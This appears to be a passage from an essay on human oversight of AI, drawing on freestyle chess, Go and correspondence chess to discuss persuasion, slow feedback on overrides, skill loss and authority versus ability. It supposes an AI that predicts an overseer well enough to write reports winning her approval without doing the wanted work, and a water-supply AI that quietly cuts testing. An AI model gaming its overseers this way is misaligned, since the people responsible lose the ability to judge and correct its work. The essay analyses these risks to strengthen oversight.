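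Better teamwork would not necessarily improve oversight, though. In the study by Shi and colleagues, help from Gemini made raters more accurate overall but worse at correcting Gemini's mistakes.

### What games leave out in the machine's favour

#### Persuasion

A chess engine gives its partner an evaluation and a line of moves. A language model can also argue for its answer, and it may have learned to do this because people rewarded answers they found convincing. *Deception Chess* describes an attempt to add this problem to chess. A player faced the engine Komodo 12 with advice from three people, one honest and two deceptive. A third party had assigned the roles randomly and in private. If such a player followed deceptive advice on only one move in twenty, they would make two bad moves in a 40-move game, and one can be enough to lose.

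Freestyle chess teams never had a partner that tried to mislead them, so their results don't show how well people would resist one.

#### Finding out who was right

A chess player who overrules an engine usually learns within hours whether it was a good idea, and can play another game the next day. Overseers often get no such feedback. Suppose a manager makes yes-or-no decisions, and that when she overrules an AI she is right 45% of the time. She does slightly more harm than good. After $n$ overrides with known outcomes, the standard error of her success rate is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For the gap between 45% and 50% to equal two standard errors, she needs

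$$0.05 = 2 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad\text{or}\quad n = 400$$

A keen online chess player could overrule an AI 400 times in a few months. A manager who overrules an AI on ten major decisions a year would need 40 years to do the same, and the AI would have changed many times by then. Her overrides could make decisions slightly worse throughout her career without anyone being able to show it.

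#### Predicting what people want

Needing a person to set the goal protects human oversight less if AI can predict what that person would choose. AI doesn't seem able to do this reliably yet. The Stanford lab notes that there are no widely trusted "human simulators" that could replace people in early tests of human and AI teams without a large gap between simulation and reality. But general models learn from a great deal of human writing and feedback, whereas chess engines didn't have to model what their partners wanted.

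Predicting people better would help a dishonest AI evade oversight, just as it would help an honest one serve them. An AI that can predict which reports an overseer will approve can write reports that win her approval without doing what she wanted. As the AI understands her better, her approval becomes weaker evidence about the quality of its work.

#### Learning judgement from the machine

Professional Go players' openings became more alike after the players began studying with engines, so they may have become less independent judges. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the stronger claim that extended use of AI agents wears down the critical thinking that oversight requires. It calls for designs that help overseers exercise their judgement, and for organisational procedures that counteract the loss of skill.

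Go is probably a favourable case, because professionals study with engines but have to compete without them. Every tournament makes them practise unaided judgement and shows them when it is poor. An engineer whose AI writes all the code has no equivalent of a tournament unless her employer creates one.

### Authority and ability

Suppose a town council puts an AI system in charge of its water supply and tells it to keep the water safe at the lowest cost. The council can change the instructions or switch the system off at any time. The system saves money by testing less often for one contaminant, and it correctly reports each month that the water passed every test. The council still has complete authority over the goal, but it has no reason to use it until someone asks why there are fewer tests than last year.

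People can keep this kind of authority if they choose to, for example by writing it into law and refusing to give an AI system control over the off switch. Competition may make this harder, but people don't need to be cleverer than the AI to do it. A law cannot, however, enable the council to notice the missing tests. The council could pay an independent laboratory to sample the water, which would help a great deal, but someone would still have to think of testing for the right contaminant.

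Correspondence chess shows that people can have full authority over decisions but little ability to improve them. The players still control every move, but their contribution has become almost impossible to detect.

The distinction also helps with a case raised by the commenter who proposed the budget test. People would still tell a well-aligned AI their preferences and give it feedback after it had overtaken them at everything else, and the commenter was unsure whether to call this a cyborg period or an AI period. People would have authority under either label, whether or not they still acted as a check.

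People can make up for some lost ability by using their authority to restrict what AI does. Shin Jin-seo protected his lead over KataGo partly by avoiding complicated fights, an approach that depended on having points to spare. A town council could similarly insist on a water system simple enough for its own engineers to understand, and reject any change that the system's operators cannot show to be safe. The town would have higher bills and miss some improvements. It can choose to accept those drawbacks, but a company whose competitors accept every change may not be able to for long.
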